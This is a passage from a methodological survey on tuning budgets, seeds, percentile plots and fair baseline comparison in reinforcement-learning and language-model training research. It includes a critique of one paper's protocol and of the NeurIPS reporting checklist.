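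Plotting expected score against the number of tuning trials can also reveal tuning that a paper left out. Dodge and colleagues estimated that a published question-answering model needed 55 trials, or 18 GPU-days, before its expected score matched the reported one. When two methods had unequal tuning budgets, Dodge and colleagues accept the result only if the method with the smaller budget won, because tuning the winner more would not have reversed the result.

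The estimate covers at most N trials and is valid only if the researcher drew the settings at random. Each score also depends partly on luck, so the curve rises even if all settings are equally good. One fix is to rank the settings by their scores on half of the seeds and apply the weights to their scores on the other half. If the other half gave 25, 48, 62, 71 and 67 in the example, from the lowest-ranked setting to the highest, the estimate for three trials would be 66.0 instead of 69.4. For offline learning, Jackson and colleagues address the same question with simulated bandit users, but also count the test episodes.

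### Percentiles over random settings

Jordan and colleagues (2020) drew new hyperparameters for every run instead of tuning them, then sorted each algorithm's scores and plotted score against percentile. The score at the 50th percentile is the median, the left end of the curve shows how often and how badly the algorithm fails, and the right end shows how well it does with a lucky setting.

One study ran 11 algorithms 10,000 times each on 15 small tasks. In their best runs, all the algorithms did nearly as well as possible, but they differed in how often they got there and how often they diverged. Two algorithms that adapt their own learning rate, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2, clearly beat the rest. An ordinary comparison of tuned scores would probably have missed this. PPO had the lowest average, but the confidence intervals for the remaining nine algorithms, including PPO, overlapped so much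 that any of them could have been third or last.

To combine tasks, Jordan and colleagues replaced each score by the share of a reference algorithm's runs that did no better. They then chose the weights on tasks and reference algorithms that made the leading algorithm's score as low as possible. This prevents an algorithm from winning just because the benchmark contains many tasks that suit it.

The percentile plot doesn't show which hyperparameter caused the failures, so it complements the curve against λ but can't replace it. It also depends on the range from which the hyperparameters are drawn. In the model example, drawing λ between 0.003 and 0.01 would make the entropy bonus look reliable, but drawing it between 0.0003 and 0.03 would not.

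### More seeds or more settings

With a fixed number of runs, every extra seed per setting leaves fewer settings to try. The trade-off has a simple form if the settings' true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and single runs vary around them with standard deviation σ. The best of n settings in a sweep with N seeds each then has a true score that exceeds the average setting's by

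$$d_n\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/N}}$$

where d_n is again the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses 60 runs, an average true score of 60, s = 5 and σ = 10.

| Settings × seeds | True score of the chosen setting | Its score in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 1 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| 20 × 3 | 66.1 | 74.3 |
| 12 × 5 | 66.1 | 70.9 |
| 6 × 10 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| 2 × 30 | 62.6 | 63.0 |

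Searching anywhere from 6 to 20 settings finds a good one about equally well here. The split between settings and seeds matters much more for the selected setting's score in the sweep, which is 20 points too high with one seed per setting and 2 points too high with ten. A researcher who reruns the selected setting on new seeds and reports those scores can therefore search many settings with few seeds each, as in *EMAgnet*. One who cannot do new runs should use more seeds and fewer settings.

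If some settings in a real sweep fail in a third of their runs, three seeds will often miss the failures, so the case for more seeds is stronger. Omi and colleagues found that seeds matter about as much as settings only among the best quarter, which suggests starting with many settings and adding seeds for the leaders.

### Peak or robust performance

Patterson and colleagues generally advise against reporting the score of the best setting for each task, because doing so makes it easy to mislead oneself about an algorithm. As before, the counterargument is that some users will tune for each task anyway.

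In the model example, the entropy bonus gains 5 points at the λ that the sweep chose. Picking one of the five non-zero values at random and tuning only the learning rate would score 61.4 on average, against 61 without the bonus. The bonus is therefore worth having for a user who can run a small sweep, but nearly useless for one who can't. The full table of λ contains both results, so the researcher doesn't have to choose which to report.

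### Rankings or explanations

Researchers also disagree, more broadly, about whether to put so much work into ranking algorithms. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) found in *Position* that, of the reinforcement-learning papers with experiments at NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared performance and about 35% had experiments meant to explain how an algorithm works.

One group of researchers argues that reliable rankings require too many runs. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance, then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several smaller sizes. They conclude that 95% intervals are trustworthy only with at least 100 runs per algorithm and task. Even then, with all tasks weighted equally, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1.

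Agarwal and colleagues had found that about ten runs per game were enough. The two findings probably don't contradict each other. Jordan and colleagues drew hyperparameters at random for each run, which adds variation, and averaged all the scores, while Agarwal and colleagues favoured the IQM, which ignores extreme runs. Comparing two well-tuned settings may take far fewer than 100 runs, but the larger number is a better guide for anyone who wants to include failures in the average.

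Rankings also do not explain why an algorithm won. Jordan and colleagues recommend adding scientific testing, their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm behaves. Ahmed and colleagues' grid experiment with exact gradients is one example. Patterson and colleagues think that findings from such experiments carry over to new tasks better than rankings do.

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, where they test whether GRPO improves a 4-billion-parameter language model that does web tasks by clicking and typing. Before GRPO, the model succeeded in 27 of 55 test episodes. They trained it 18 times, varying the learning rate, the KL coefficient λ, the clipping range, the starting model and the seed. The best runs succeeded in two more episodes than the model did before GRPO, and Gan, Cai and colleagues warn that picking the best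 run overstates the result. Changing λ moved the success rate by at most two percentage points. One setting looked clearly better when they added more test episodes, but it lost its advantage when they repeated the training with six seeds.

A ranking alone would have shown no benefit from GRPO. Gan and colleagues then picked tasks on which the model succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most likely one. On those tasks, the same training raised success by up to 22 points. Other researchers can measure this difference between sampling and taking the most likely action before training, whichever algorithm they use.

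Explanations can fail to generalise too. In the 4-billion-parameter model, success rose and fell with the number of independent directions that the late layers used to represent information, but this correlation did not hold in an 8-billion-parameter version. Someone choosing between two algorithms also still needs to know which one works better on tasks like theirs. Jordan and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but stop treating them as sufficient evidence.

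### A language-model protocol

*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of the rules followed to treat the baselines fairly, which is rare in papers on reasoning training. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for a model with 14 billion parameters. The method has a language model write some answers at a low sampling temperature and others at a high one, and uses the difference in reward to decide how much exploration to encourage.

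| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no entropy bonus | 67.0 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.0001 | 67.8 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.001 | 66.7 |
| Strongest other baselines | 68.0 |
| TGRL | 69.4 |

All methods used the same starting model, training data, number of answers per question, main optimiser settings, test procedure and rule for choosing checkpoints. The researchers released the configurations and included λ = 0 in the comparison. These choices exclude many of the unfair advantages a new method can have.

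The rules do not specify how many settings to test for each method. The researchers tested the entropy bonus at two values of λ, 0.0001 and 0.001. The lower value did better, so the best λ could lie below 0.0001 or between the two. For TGRL, they compared five values of the high temperature and three ways of dividing the four answers between the temperatures.

The division between low-temperature and high-temperature answers matters most. TGRL scored 69.4 with one low-temperature answer and three high-temperature ones, 67.1 with two of each, and 68.1 with three low and one high. Lin and colleagues say they chose the division from this comparison. Its scores come from the same six tests as the main results, although their rules require choosing hyperparameters on validation scores only. With either of the other divisions, TGRL would have been level with the best baselines or behind them. The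 validation score used to select checkpoints also overlaps with the tests, because it is the sum of the scores on two of the six, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

The mathematics results for GRPO and TGRL come from evaluations repeated with five sampling seeds, not five training seeds. On AIME 2024, the 14-billion model scored 57.3 ± 3.8 with GRPO and 64.2 ± 4.1 with TGRL. TGRL had the highest average at all three model sizes tested, which is better evidence than any single margin. But the protocol equalises the training conditions much more than the tuning, and the lead of 1.4 points is small enough that differences in tuning could explain it.

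### What checklists require

NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with their papers, and Lin and colleagues reprint theirs. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and give a short justification. Several questions bear on sweeps:

- Authors must say whether they specify all training and test details, including the hyperparameters and how they chose them.
- They must say whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. The guidelines ask them to state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as initialisation or the whole run.
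- They must say whether they describe the computing resources. The guidelines ask for the compute of each run, an estimate of the total, and whether the project used more than the reported experiments, for instance in failed runs.

The last point comes closest to covering a tuning budget, but none of these questions requires authors to report the search range or the number of settings per method, to tune the baselines equally, or to use new seeds for the final scores. Authors can also answer yes to the question about error bars after varying only the sampling seed. Lin and colleagues answered yes, although their mathematics results vary only the sampling seed.

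Dodge and colleagues proposed a stricter list of what to report for natural language processing in 2019. It includes the search bounds for each hyperparameter, the number of trials, the method of choosing values and the expected score as a function of the number of trials. They checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference, and none reported everything on the list. Of these papers, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the search bounds. Readers of most of the papers could therefore copy at least some of the best settings but couldn't tell how many the researchers had tried.
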